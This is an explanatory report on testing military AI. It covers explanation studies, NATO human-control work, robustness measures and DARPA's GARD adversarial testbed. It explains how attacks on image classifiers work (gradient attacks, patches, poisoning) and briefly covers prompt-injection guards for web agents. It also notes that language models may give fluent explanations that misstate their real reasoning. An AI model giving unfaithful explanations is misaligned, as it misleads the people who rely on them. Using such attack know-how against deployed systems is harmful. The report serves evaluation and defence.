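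Inaccurate explanations can make people perform worse than they would with no explanation. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) asked people to review videos using software that recognised activities in them. Some people saw explanations that accurately reflected the software's reasoning, some saw inaccurate ones, and some saw none. Those who saw inaccurate explanations did significantly worse than either of the other groups. They were also less inclined to agree with the software, so in this case the explanations reduced trust instead of inflating it. Eric Ragan, from DARPA's XAI programme, was one of the researchers.

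In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), having people debug an AI system before using it did not improve their judgement about when to rely on it. The exercise was meant to reduce excessive trust by showing people where the system fails, but the paper warns that seeing its weaknesses may lead them to rely on it too little. For example, an analyst who has just learned that a system makes mistakes in mud might also reject its correct labels from dry roads.

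Explanations have helped in other experiments. Researchers in Austria studied people who used an AI system to help identify mushrooms, where a wrong answer could be dangerous. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* reports that visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and more correct decisions. The explanations may have helped because a person can compare a highlighted gill or stem with the mushroom in front of them, which the drone analyst, who has only the picture, cannot do.

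### The objection to explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If a simple explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model some of the time.

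This objection applies directly to the method used by Texas A&M's team in XAI, which trained a simple model to imitate a complex one and then used the simple model to explain the complex one's decisions. Suppose the imitation agrees with the drone's classifier on 900 of 1,000 pictures. For the other 100, it explains a decision that the classifier did not make. Even when the two agree, they may rely on different parts of the picture, such as a turret for the imitation and mud for the classifier, so the analyst cannot tell which explanations to believe.

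Rudin also disputed that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, especially for data in which each item already means something to a reader, such as a person's age or criminal record. Gunning and Aha's graph of the trade-off is notional, so it is not evidence against her view.

The usual reply is that models working on raw pictures need neural networks, because a single pixel means nothing on its own and neural networks are the best tool for finding meaningful parts. The software in the video study by Nourani and colleagues was a compromise. A neural network recognised things in the video, and a separate probabilistic model, whose reasoning the software could explain, used them to identify the activity. Rudin answered that neural networks can be interpretable too, if their designers make them compare parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from their training data.

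Another reply is that an imperfect explanation can be good enough for finding faults. In work by Berkeley's XAI team, software used explanations to check whether a classifier was using the right part of a picture, and corrected some of its mistakes. Accuracy in telling similar types of aircraft apart rose from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, according to Turek. Carnegie Mellon built a tool to help people find classifiers that someone had poisoned during training, and as of September 2020 a person with the tool did better than the automated systems alone. Unlike an analyst with a few seconds to decide about a truck, a developer can test any suspicion that such a tool raises, so a misleading explanation wastes time but need not lead to a bad decision.

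The experiments support Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations, which were worse than no explanation in the video study. But the experiments do not show that faithful explanations are enough. Anderson and colleagues took care not to simplify their explanations, and people still struggled with the amount of detail. An interpretable model seems the better choice for the drone if it performs as well as an opaque one, but somebody would still have to check that analysts could use it.

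### NATO's work on human control

NATO's closest counterpart to XAI's user studies is its research on "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real influence over what an AI system does instead of merely approving its outputs. Explanations matter here because an officer who does not know why a drone chose a target has little control over the drone. Explanations are not enough, though, because the officer also needs the time, training and authority to stop it.

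HFM-330, a task group of the STO's Human Factors and Medicine panel, spent four years examining what meaningful human control is and how future systems could satisfy it. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* describes a report that the STO released in January 2026, which seems to be the group's work. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, there was broad agreement that human control is necessary but not on what it involves in practice. The group concluded that control depends on people and organisations as well as technology, so it is not a simple attribute that a system either has or lacks.

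The panel also held a symposium with about 180 participants, summarised in NATO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*. It treated the speed and complexity of modern warfare as the real challenge, and fears of "killer robots" as more of a perceived one. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a symposium paper that draws on HFM-330's work, explains that armed forces may want a human involved for performance, safety, legal or ethical reasons. Many will use human-machine teaming, in which designers divide functions between people and software to suit those aims.

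XAI's experiments tested a narrower question than the NATO work addressed, namely whether a person does better with a particular explanation than without it. The NATO work relied on specialists' judgement of what people need. In the Oregon State game, some people ran out of time even though they had 8 minutes for most decisions, so XAI's explanations may be of little use at the speed that worried the symposium's participants. The NATO approach has a different weakness, because specialists can agree that an officer needs an explanation without knowing whether any available explanation would help her.

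Some people judge an explanation by whether experts agree that it meets a real need, and others by whether it helps users make better decisions. Expert agreement is sometimes the only practical test, because nobody can run a controlled experiment during a battle, and some needs, such as an investigator's need for a reliable record, have little to do with better decisions.

But if a ministry buys explanation software to improve decisions, expert agreement is not enough. Empty explanations can raise trust, and people can prefer an explanation that makes them perform worse. Knowledge of AI is a poor safeguard, as the data scientists who overrated their models show. If the ministry needs a record, it can test the record by giving it to an investigator and seeing whether she can work out what happened. HFM-330's idea of control could be tested by measuring how often officers stop a simulated system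 in time when it goes wrong.

Understanding a system is not a safe substitute for such tests either. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), people who saw an improved explanation of a game-playing program understood its general principles better but predicted its next moves less accurately. Some appear to have followed the explanation too closely. It listed the program's five best moves, which taught them that scores mattered in the program's choices but did not help them guess which move it would choose.

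### Newer evidence and language models

Later research has not produced a simple answer. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants, Haag set out to reconcile earlier experiments, some of which had found that explanations improved decisions while others had found hardly any effect or a harmful one. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers*, a separate review of 107 experiments found that researchers still lacked a clear account of how explanations change what users think and how this affects real outcomes. Psychologists in DARPA's XAI programme had tried to describe the same process.

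Part of the trouble may be that researchers measure the wrong things. At a 2025 seminar recorded in Dagstuhl's *Explainability in Focus*, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow discussed why so many studies do this, and returned to the aims people had for explainable AI in 2016. Explanations were supposed to give the reasoning behind a decision, increase users' understanding, and be useful to people without knowledge of AI, so that they would trust the system appropriately. Asking users whether they liked an explanation doesn't test any of these aims.

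Most of these experiments used systems that choose from a short list of answers. Armed forces are also interested in large language models, which can write a report or summarise a hundred pages of intelligence. The findings about people probably apply better to these models than the findings about particular methods do. The 2024 review *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* predicts that a wrong mental model of the system will lead people to rely on it too much or too little, much as with other AI systems. It also suggests that people may form a more accurate picture of a system's abilities and limits as they use it more.

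The methods are harder to transfer to language models. In the Rutgers experiment, people had to predict which of two labels a classifier would choose. A language model can phrase the same summary in thousands of ways, so asking people to predict its exact output would be pointless. A saliency map is also harder to read when an answer draws on many passages, and the important influence may be something the model learned in training that isn't shown on the screen.

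A language model can also write its own explanation. Such explanations are easy to produce and read, but they are generated text too and need not describe how the model reached its answer. If the drone's software were a language model, it could call the truck a tank because of the mud and then write a convincing sentence about a turret. Rudin's objection applies to that sentence as much as to Texas A&M's imitation model. If random explanations can raise trust in a classifier, fluent and plausible ones might well raise it more, although this is a guess based on the older experiments.

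Researchers could still test these explanations by the standard XAI set for its own. They could give staff officers a set of summaries, some with planted errors, and show half the officers the model's explanations. If that half caught more errors without rejecting more correct statements, the explanations would have helped.

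## How a NATO task group surveyed measures of robustness

Explanations may help an analyst catch a classifier's mistakes, but armed forces also want it to make fewer when conditions worsen, so they need a way to measure robustness. Task group IST-169 reviewed candidate measures in a 2021 paper by de Marchi and colleagues. The paper's ten authors, from eight nations, sorted the published research and explained it to a military audience, without building a new defence or attacking a classifier.

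### "Robustness in the face of what?"

The task group asked "robustness in the face of what?" and gave six answers. The table applies each answer to the drone that labels vehicles as tanks, trucks or school buses.

| Condition | How the drone might meet it |
|---|---|
| Uncertain data | Rain on the lens blurs the picture |
| Variation within the training population | A familiar type of tank appears at a slightly different angle |
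| Inputs from outside that population | The drone flies over snow after training on summer pictures |
| Limited data | The training set has thousands of trucks but only a dozen tanks |
| Novel situations | The enemy starts using a vehicle that fits none of the three labels |
| Adversarial action | Someone puts a sticker on a tank so that the software sees a school bus |

The list works well for questioning sellers. A company that reports only how its classifier performs on images with altered pixels has covered one kind of adversarial action, and a buyer can ask about the other five conditions. The list works less well as a test plan because the conditions overlap. Putting a sticker on a tank to fool a classifier is an attack, but it also creates an input from outside the training population. Limited data is a problem in how the classifier was made, and it probably causes some of the failures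 under the other headings.

Still, the group was right to separate the conditions, because a classifier that does well under one may do badly under another. In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) compared five classifiers on each of three image tasks. They used generative models, which can turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. Changing those numbers slightly alters something a person would recognise, whereas a typical attack adds faint noise to the pixels.

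The classifiers that best withstood these realistic changes tended to be the ones with the highest ordinary accuracy. The researchers found no such link between withstanding realistic changes and resisting noise attacks. An armed force that buys the classifier with the best score against noise may therefore not get the one that copes best with a new angle or different light. However, the study tested only fifteen classifiers, and the method depends on a generative model that has learned its subject well, which a country could not train with only a dozen pictures of tanks.

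### Who needs the measure

De Marchi and colleagues also pointed out that a developer, a system designer, a security assessor and an operator need different things from a measure of robustness.

The developer may try dozens of versions of the classifier and wants a quick score that shows whether the latest one is an improvement. The system designer, who has to fit the classifier into an aircraft, needs to know how often it fails and in what conditions, so that she can add a second sensor or a runtime monitor where it is weak. The security assessor has to assume a competent enemy who will look for the easiest way to fool the classifier, however well it does on average.

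An operator can't use an average over many pictures to decide whether to believe the label on the one in front of him. A measure for that single picture is more useful, such as the smallest change that would alter its label. If a tiny change would turn "tank" into "truck", he has a reason to look again. But a label can be wrong even when only a large change would alter it. For example, a classifier that has learned to detect mud may keep calling a muddy truck a "tank" however much noise is added to the picture.

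### Three measures and a worked example

Robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, probably suits the developer best. The group's paper also covers two measures from Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. Both start from the smallest change that alters the label of a given picture. Call this *r*, and measure it by the largest change to any single pixel value. For a perturbation limit ε,

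adversarial frequency = share of pictures for which *r* ≤ ε

adversarial severity = average of *r* over the pictures for which *r* ≤ ε

Frequency measures how often an attacker could succeed within the limit. Severity measures the smallest change the attacker would need, averaged over those cases. It ignores the other pictures because, if a classifier withstands every change up to the limit, Bastani and colleagues do not care how much larger a change it could withstand.

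This example uses two classifiers, A and B, and five test pictures. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.03, or about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change to each picture | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.001, 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 |
| Changes within the limit | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Adversarial frequency | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
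| Adversarial severity | (0.01 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.015 | 0.001 |

B fails half as often as A, but the change that causes its one failure is only a fifteenth as large as A's average. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important measure in most cases and would use severity to choose between classifiers with similar frequencies. On that advice, the system designer should prefer B. The security assessor might hesitate, because the change that makes B fail, 0.001, is about a quarter of one brightness step on the usual scale. He would want to know what was wrong with that picture before approving the aircraft.

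The ranking also depends on the limit. If ε were 0.005 instead of 0.03, A would have a frequency of zero while B's would still be 20 per cent, and A would look more robust. Norway and Canada could therefore test the same two classifiers with the same measure but buy different classifiers because they chose different limits.

Adversarial frequency counts any change of label as a failure, even if the original label was wrong, whereas robust accuracy counts any wrong label under attack. A program that labelled every picture "tank" would have an adversarial frequency of zero, because its label would never change, but its robust accuracy would be no higher than the share of tanks among the pictures. A buyer who asks for frequency should therefore ask for ordinary accuracy as well.

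### A quotation that lost its meaning

Severity is easy to misread because a smaller number means a worse failure, one that the attacker can cause with less change to the input. When Bastani and colleagues write of a network with "low adversarial severity", they mean that its failures are mild and the number is high. In such a network, they explain, "most adversarial examples are about ε distance away from the original point", so the attacker has to use nearly all of the allowed change.

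De Marchi and colleagues quote this passage, but the words they add in brackets reverse its meaning. They most likely took "low severity" to mean a low number. A later review, *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), keeps the original meaning, but it follows the 2016 wording so closely that it hardly counts as independent confirmation. The definitions are enough to show that the original meaning is correct, because an average of 0.015 or 0.001 can only mean that the successful changes were small.

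The mistake could affect a purchase. Someone who took a low number to mean mild failures would conclude that B beats A on both measures and miss the one thing about B that should worry the assessor.

A second difference, over whether to apply the limit ε, makes this worse. In their sentence about severity, de Marchi and colleagues average the smallest successful change over all the pictures, with no limit. Buzhinsky and colleagues describe severity in the same way, and see an advantage in not having to choose ε. But B's failures were more severe than A's with the limit, whereas without it A's average is 0.136 and B's is 0.230, so B looks more robust. Most of B's average comes from two pictures on which an attack succeeds only by changing pixels by 0.40 or 0.50, which anybody would notice.

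Neither version is wrong, but a report that gives "adversarial severity" without a formula is of little use. A group of allies should be good at agreeing on a definition. Nobody in IST-169 had to calculate anything with these measures, and trying them on five pictures would probably have exposed the problem.

### Why a measured score is usually too high

All three measures depend on finding the changes that fool a classifier. An exhaustive search is infeasible for a large neural network, so Bastani and colleagues searched only the region around each picture in which the network behaves like a linear function. This search can miss a closer adversarial example outside the region, which would make the classifier seem more robust than it is.

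Their experiments on handwritten digits showed how this can mislead a developer. They trained a network on adversarial examples produced by an existing attack. The network looked more robust when they measured it with the same attack, but not when they used their own search. It had learned to resist one method of finding its weaknesses, but still had those weaknesses. A network trained on examples from their own search did better on both tests.

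Four years later, Croce and Hein (2020), two researchers at the University of Tübingen, checked how common the problem was. For *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they collected defended classifiers from recent papers and attacked them again. De Marchi and colleagues report that measured robustness fell by more than 10 per cent in 13 of 49 cases, and by more than 30 per cent in 8 of them.

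The original tables confirm the counts and show that the falls are in percentage points of robust accuracy, so a fall from 60 to 45 per cent counts as 15. As a share of the reported robustness, the same fall is 25 per cent. Counted that way, the totals differ, with 19 of the 49 classifiers losing more than 10 per cent of their reported robustness and 13 losing more than 30 per cent.

### How the stronger attacks worked

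Most of the original papers had relied on an attack called projected gradient descent, or on weaker versions of it. The attacker starts with the picture, or with a slightly altered copy, and calculates how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. He then moves every pixel a short step in the direction that increases the error. If a pixel has gone past the limit, he pulls it back, and then he repeats the whole process:

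*x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ + *η* · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ)))

Here *x*ₖ is the altered picture after *k* steps, *L* is the error, ∇*L* gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the error, *η* is the step length, and *P* pulls the result back inside the limit.

Croce and Hein found two common reasons for this attack to fail. One is its fixed step size, which rarely suits every classifier or the whole search. Their version starts with long steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image it has found.

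The other is the usual formula for the error. When a classifier is very confident, changing any one pixel hardly changes its error, and the computer rounds the tiny slope down to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by multiplying all of the classifier's internal scores by a large number. The labels stay the same and the classifier is no sturdier, but the attack stops working. So the researchers wrote a second formula that this scaling doesn't affect. One classifier was right 81.3 per cent of the time without an attack, and 79.7 per cent of the time under their improved attack with the usual formula. With the new formula, the figure fell to 41.2 per cent.

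They combined both versions with two existing attacks. One searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the other tries random changes to square patches without using gradients. A classifier was counted as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeded. They used the same settings for every classifier so that nobody could tune the test to favour or disadvantage a particular defence.

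The new results changed the defences' ranking as well as their scores. The table shows five of the 25 classifiers the researchers tested on one popular set of small photographs, with a limit of 8 steps. The ranks are calculated from their results.

| Classifier defended by | Reported robust accuracy | Reported rank | Robust accuracy in the re-test | Rank in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.5% | 17 |
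| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 2 | 26.9% | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.5% | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 4 | 36.6% | 16 |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.0% | 17 | 44.0% | 10 |

A buyer who trusted the published figures would have chosen the defence that came 17th in the re-test. The NATO paper also lists Zhang and Wang's defence. The oldest defence in the table, published by Madry and colleagues in 2018, trains a classifier on adversarial examples and lost only 3 points. Several newer defences that were reported to beat it turned out to be weaker.

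The re-test gave a lower figure than the original paper in 48 of the 49 cases. In the other case, it was 0.03 points higher. That classifier's developers had restarted their own attack 180 times, using far more computation than the re-test. Developers could therefore measure their own defences accurately if they attacked them hard enough.

The re-test figures are not final either. Croce and Hein offered their set of attacks as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it would find every weakness. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent, which fell to 18.5 per cent in the re-test. When the researchers ran the random search for longer on 500 of the pictures, the figure dropped to 8 per cent. They also did not choose the classifiers at random, since some developers did not reply or could not supply their models. Developers who expected their defence to fail may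 have been less willing to help, so the true proportion of inflated scores could be higher.

The strength of the attack can matter more than the choice of measure, so when a seller quotes a robustness figure, a ministry should ask which attacks produced it, who ran them and how long the search was allowed to run.

### What a survey can settle

IST-169's paper helps military buyers ask better questions, such as which of the six conditions a test covered, which kind of user the measure was for, and whether a stronger attack might lower the score. Experts who lend part of their time to a group can produce such guidance cheaply. It stays useful after particular defences fail, because the questions do not depend on any one product.

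The paper classifies the choices but leaves the decision to the reader, and the group ran no common test that might have favoured one measure. The main argument for doing research by agreement was that the Canadians could then rely on a Norwegian figure for accuracy. But the two countries could both follow the paper's advice and still choose different measures, limits and attacks.

The group's decision not to choose one measure of robustness for every purpose is defensible. If a developer and an operator need different things, a single NATO measure would serve at least one of them badly, and sellers would soon design their products to score well on it. A standard attack chosen in 2018 would also have been out of date by 2020. But these reasons don't explain why the group could not recommend a measure for each kind of user, with a formula, a limit and a minimum set of attacks.

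The group could probably also have run a small common test. Croce and Hein had put their attacks online by the time the group's paper appeared. The attacks needed no tuning and took about as much computing as developers already used to test their own defences. Each of the eight nations could have run them at home on one of its own classifiers and reported the ordinary accuracy, the limit, the robust accuracy and the type of sensor, without sharing any images.

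The scores would not have been strictly comparable, because the pictures differed, and the attacks would have covered only one of the six conditions. But the group would have learned whether military classifiers fail the same way as those in academic papers, which it could not learn by surveying the papers. DARPA was funding test software of this kind through its GARD programme in the same years.

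Governments might still have refused such a test, because a table of eight national scores would have shown whose classifier was easiest to fool. It is not known whether anyone in the group proposed one.

The paper concentrates on how to measure robustness and leaves out most of the other work IST-169 had planned. Its abstract reads more like the group's plan than a summary, and parts of it are in the future tense. The group planned to study tampering during training, the recording of decisions, and the documents a customer should demand from a seller. It also wanted to protect systems in operation, where an enemy might feed fake sensor data straight into fast analysis. It expected the decision records of a very complex system to grow beyond what a person could follow.

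No final report from the group seems to be public, so it is hard to say how much of its plan it carried out. It may have delivered a report that only governments can read. The closest it has to successors are two task groups on AI assurance and adversarial attack, which the same panel planned to start in 2024. Their titles cover much of what IST-169 left open, but there is no public evidence that either group took over its work.

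## How DARPA tested defences against adversarial attack

While IST-169 compared robustness measures on paper, teams in DARPA's GARD programme built defences for others to attack on a common testbed. DARPA wanted defences that would hold against broad classes of attack, because most defences available in 2019 stopped only the specific attack they were designed for.

### What the teams had to build

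DARPA split the work on defences into two parts. TA1.1 covered theory, and each team had to make progress on at least one of four questions: how to measure robustness, what makes a model vulnerable, in which situations defence is possible, and what resources, such as computing power, a defence needs. TA1.2 covered the defences themselves, and DARPA described it in its call as the heart of the programme. The testbed was a separate area, TA2.

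Several rules pushed the teams towards general defences. A defence had to work for more than one task, such as both finding vehicles in a picture and labelling them. Its score depended on how many kinds of attack it withstood and how well it withstood each. Software that only warned of an attack was out of scope. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world, where an attacker alters an object instead of a file.

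| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1–12 | 13–30 | 31–48 |
| Main review or delivery | Month 12 | Month 29 | Month 48 |
| Tasks | Find, locate and classify objects | The same, plus prediction | As in Phase 2 |
| New attacks | Altered inputs or poisoned training data | Black-box attacks, combined attacks, hidden triggers | White-box attacks, more computing power |
| Mistakes to reduce | None named | Missed objects | Errors chosen by the attacker |

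A black-box attacker can submit pictures to a classifier and see only its answers, while a white-box attacker knows the whole model. Under this schedule, a defence could meet the Phase 2 target of recovering 70 per cent of the lost accuracy before it faced an attacker who knew how it worked. The teams may have met such an attacker sooner, because DARPA also promised in its call to include scenarios with every level of attacker knowledge. The documentation for Armory, GARD's testbed, lists black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks for a test on recognising speakers by voice.

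### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the university group with a new defence for the drone's vehicle classifier has won its award. With invented figures, a test might go like this:

1. The evaluators choose the task and decide what counts as a successful attack. The attacker may be content with any wrong label, or may want the classifier to call a tank a school bus.
2. They fix what the attacker knows, how much of the picture he may change and how much computing power he may use.
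3. They run the undefended classifier on 1,000 unaltered pictures, and it labels 95 per cent correctly.
4. They attack it, and its accuracy falls to 35 per cent.
5. They install the defence and repeat both tests. The classifier now labels 94 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly, and 80 per cent of the pictures under attack.
6. They attack again with a method adapted to the defence, and accuracy falls to 48 per cent.

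If the evaluators stopped after the fifth step, the defence would have recovered 45 of the 60 lost points, and its score of 0.75 would meet the Phase 2 target. After the sixth step, it has recovered only 13 of the 60, and its score of 0.22 is below even the Phase 1 target of 0.3.

The sixth step uses an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after a defence is complete, using knowledge of how that defence works. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker has to be allowed to adapt again.

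The same paper recommends counting a picture as correctly classified only if none of several attacks on it succeeds, a rule that Croce and Hein later followed. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures correctly and two attacks each fool it on 300 of them. Each attack alone leaves 70 per cent of the labels correct. But if the attacks succeed on entirely different pictures, an attacker who can try both leaves only 40 per cent correct.

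Existing attacks were tuned against older defences, so they may fail against a new one even if it is weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore treats surviving them as necessary but as little evidence of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied this advice to thirteen published defences. The researchers read each defence's original paper for signs of a remaining weakness, built an attack to exploit it, and got past the defence. Their aim was to check whether the original tests had been good enough, so they did not conclude that the ideas behind the defences were worthless.

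DARPA allowed only published attacks in GARD. The testbed's builders could adapt those attacks to a scenario, but a defence might still score well because nobody had yet published an attack suited to it. The rule let DARPA set the same attacks for every team, but it made the programme a less severe test than one by researchers free to invent new attacks for each defence.

Tests of language models have had the same problem. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks hidden as instructions in text that Google's model will read, criticises many academic tests for using attacks that take no account of the defence. The 2018 paper had already called adaptive attacks a necessary part of any proposal.

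### Who supplies the attack, the pictures and the practice

GARD's public tools serve different purposes (DARPA, 2021). Armory evaluates a defence by running it through a scenario with known attacks. Researchers can change the conditions, so a second laboratory can repeat the test or make it harder.

Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models. The Toolbox began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code. DARPA then paid to add datasets and evaluation methods, hoping to make it a standard.

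APRICOT is a set of images for research on physical adversarial patches, such as the sticker on the tank. A patch has to keep working when the camera angle and light change, so two laboratories that print and photograph their own patches may get different results from the same defence. With APRICOT, they can use the same images.

Google's researchers added a collection of defences that they knew to be broken. Each uses a common idea that sounds convincing, and newcomers can practise finding out why it fails. Publishing them was sensible, since the thirteen defences in the 2020 study had failed partly because their designers had not attacked them well enough.

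### Defences that made things worse

The results published with Armory include baselines, which show how an ordinary model performed with and without a simple defence. These are the scores the teams had to improve on, not the scores of GARD's best defences.

In one test, a classifier labelled 93 per cent of a set of aerial photographs correctly. According to Armory's documentation, accuracy fell to 23 per cent when an attacker put the same patch on every picture, and to 6 per cent when the attacker added the same pattern of noise to each. To meet the Phase 3 target against the noise, a defence would have had to raise accuracy from 6 to almost 89 per cent. The baseline defence only compressed each picture as a JPEG file, which can remove fine alterations.

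Finding objects in satellite pictures is a harder task. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* gives scores from 0 to 1, which rise when a program finds the right objects in the right places and fall when it raises false alarms. Without an attack, the program scored 0.284 undefended and 0.232 with the baseline defence, so the defence itself lowered the score by almost a fifth. The last column applies GARD's main formula to the published figures.

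| Attack | Patch size in pixels | Score without defence | Score with defence | Share of loss recovered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 | −0.02 |
| Masked PGD | 75 × 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 |
| Masked PGD | 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.08 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 × 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 × 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 | −0.38 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 × 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 | −0.07 |

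In four of the six tests, the program did worse with the defence than without it, and its best result was barely a third of the Phase 1 target. The first attack also did slightly less damage to the undefended program with the largest patch than with the middle-sized one. The strongest possible attack should do at least as much damage with a larger patch, because the attacker could leave the outer part unchanged. The difference may be chance, since the test used only 100 pictures, or the search for the best patch may have stopped too early.

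These figures also show a fault in GARD's second measure, which divides the performance a new defence recovers by the performance a baseline defence recovers. Against the middle-sized Robust DPatch, the baseline defence reduced performance by a further 0.038. A perfect new defence would recover 0.100 but score about −2.6, so it would look like a failure because the baseline defence had made performance worse.

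Speech recognition had similar problems. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a program got 10 per cent of words wrong on clean recordings without a defence and 13 per cent with one. One attack raised these figures to 46 and 53 per cent, so the defended program was worse in both conditions. A defence helped slightly against attacks on video tracking. Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* measures how far the program's box overlaps the true position of the object it is following. In the final test, which used only 20 videos, the attack reduced the overlap from 0.52 to 0.15 without the defence and from 0.45 to 0.17 with it.

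The defence did better in a test with simulated street scenes, where the program seems to have used both colour and depth. In Armory's results, an adversarial patch raised the number of imaginary objects per picture from 1 to about 23, while the share of real objects found fell only from 94 to 75 per cent. With the defence, the program reported about 14 imaginary objects per picture and found 83 per cent of the real ones. For the drone's operator, an attack like this might fill the screen with tanks that don't exist, which could be as disruptive as hiding the real ones, and a single accuracy score would not distinguish between the two.

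The same set of results does not include a defended score for this patch against a program that used colour alone. According to the note, the compression software was not fully differentiable, so it was not possible to calculate how small changes to the picture would affect the result, as the attack required. The testers could have published a score from an attack that ignored the compression, but omitting the score was more honest because that attack would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

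### Training a model on attacks

The call suggested a stronger defence as a baseline, the adversarial training that Madry and colleagues had published. For each training picture, the computer searches for the altered version that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the model to label that version correctly. In symbols, it looks for the model settings *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max *L*(*θ*, *x′*, *y*) over every *x′* within ε of *x* ]

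where *L* is the error and ε is the perturbation limit. The inner search is the attack, and the outer one is ordinary training. As the model improves, the attack has to find new weaknesses.

Adversarial training is attractive because it doesn't depend on how an attacker finds a harmful change. If the search during training finds the most harmful change within the set limit, a model that withstands it can withstand every other change within that limit. But the search is slow and can miss the worst case. An attack with ten steps needs ten calculations of how the error responds to the pixels, and adjusting the model needs another, so adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

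In Croce and Hein's re-test, Madry's defence had a robust accuracy of only 44 per cent, meaning that it mislabelled more than half of the images under a barely visible attack. A drone with that error rate would be hard to approve.

Researchers now use the same idea to protect AI agents that browse the web. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard program that looks for hidden instructions on web pages. An attacking program writes instructions designed to get past the current guard, and a checking program throws out any that make no sense or would not be a real attack. The guard then trains on the instructions that succeeded, with ten collected for each website or platform.

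The checking program takes the place of ε. A formula defines exactly what an attacker may do to a picture, so researchers can agree on which attacks a model should withstand. With text, somebody has to judge whether an instruction is plausible, and another researcher's checker might accept different ones. The training can still improve the guard, but without a precise definition of the possible attacks, it is hard to prove anything about all of them.

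### What a certificate proves

Such a proof exists for some changes to pictures. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, in which the software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, labels them all and chooses the most common label.

An attacker who alters the original picture shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new copies look much like copies that the software might have made anyway. The vote can therefore move only a little, and a formula gives the smallest change that could overturn it:

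*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p*, which must be more than half, is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Φ⁻¹(*p*) converts that share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28. *R* is the certified radius, which means that no change shorter than *R* can alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

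Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and 940 of 1,000 noisy copies of a picture receive the label "tank". The copies are only a sample, but the software can be 99.9 per cent sure that the true share is at least 0.9. The certified radius is then

0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32

An attacker could change one value by nearly a third of its full range without altering the label, but 0.32 is very little when the changes are spread across the picture. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. Changing each by 8 brightness steps, which a person would hardly notice, makes a change about 12 units long, or 38 times the certified radius. A sticker covering 50 by 50 pixels, with every value changed by half its range, makes a change about 43 units long, which is also too large for the certificate to cover.

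Doubling the noise level *σ* to 0.5 would double the radius if the vote stayed the same, but the noisier copies are harder to label. If only 70 per cent of them received the label "tank", the radius would shrink to 0.26.

A certified label can still be wrong, so researchers count the pictures whose labels are both correct and certified to a chosen radius. Certification is also slow, because the classifier has to run 1,000 times for each picture. A computer that normally labels 100 pictures a second would need ten seconds to certify one.

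*Position* (2025), a paper supported by Australia's defence science organisation, argues that certified robustness needs much more work before people can widely rely on it to secure AI. It expresses hope that the technique will eventually help where the stakes are high.

### Whether GARD delivered its guarantee

The programme's full name was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, but its targets did not require a guarantee. A defence could meet the final target even if 5 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack was not recovered, and meeting it would show only that the defence had withstood the attacks used in the test. In the call, DARPA came closest to requiring a guarantee when it asked the theory teams for defences with known limits on their performance, which would depend on the attacker's situation and resources.

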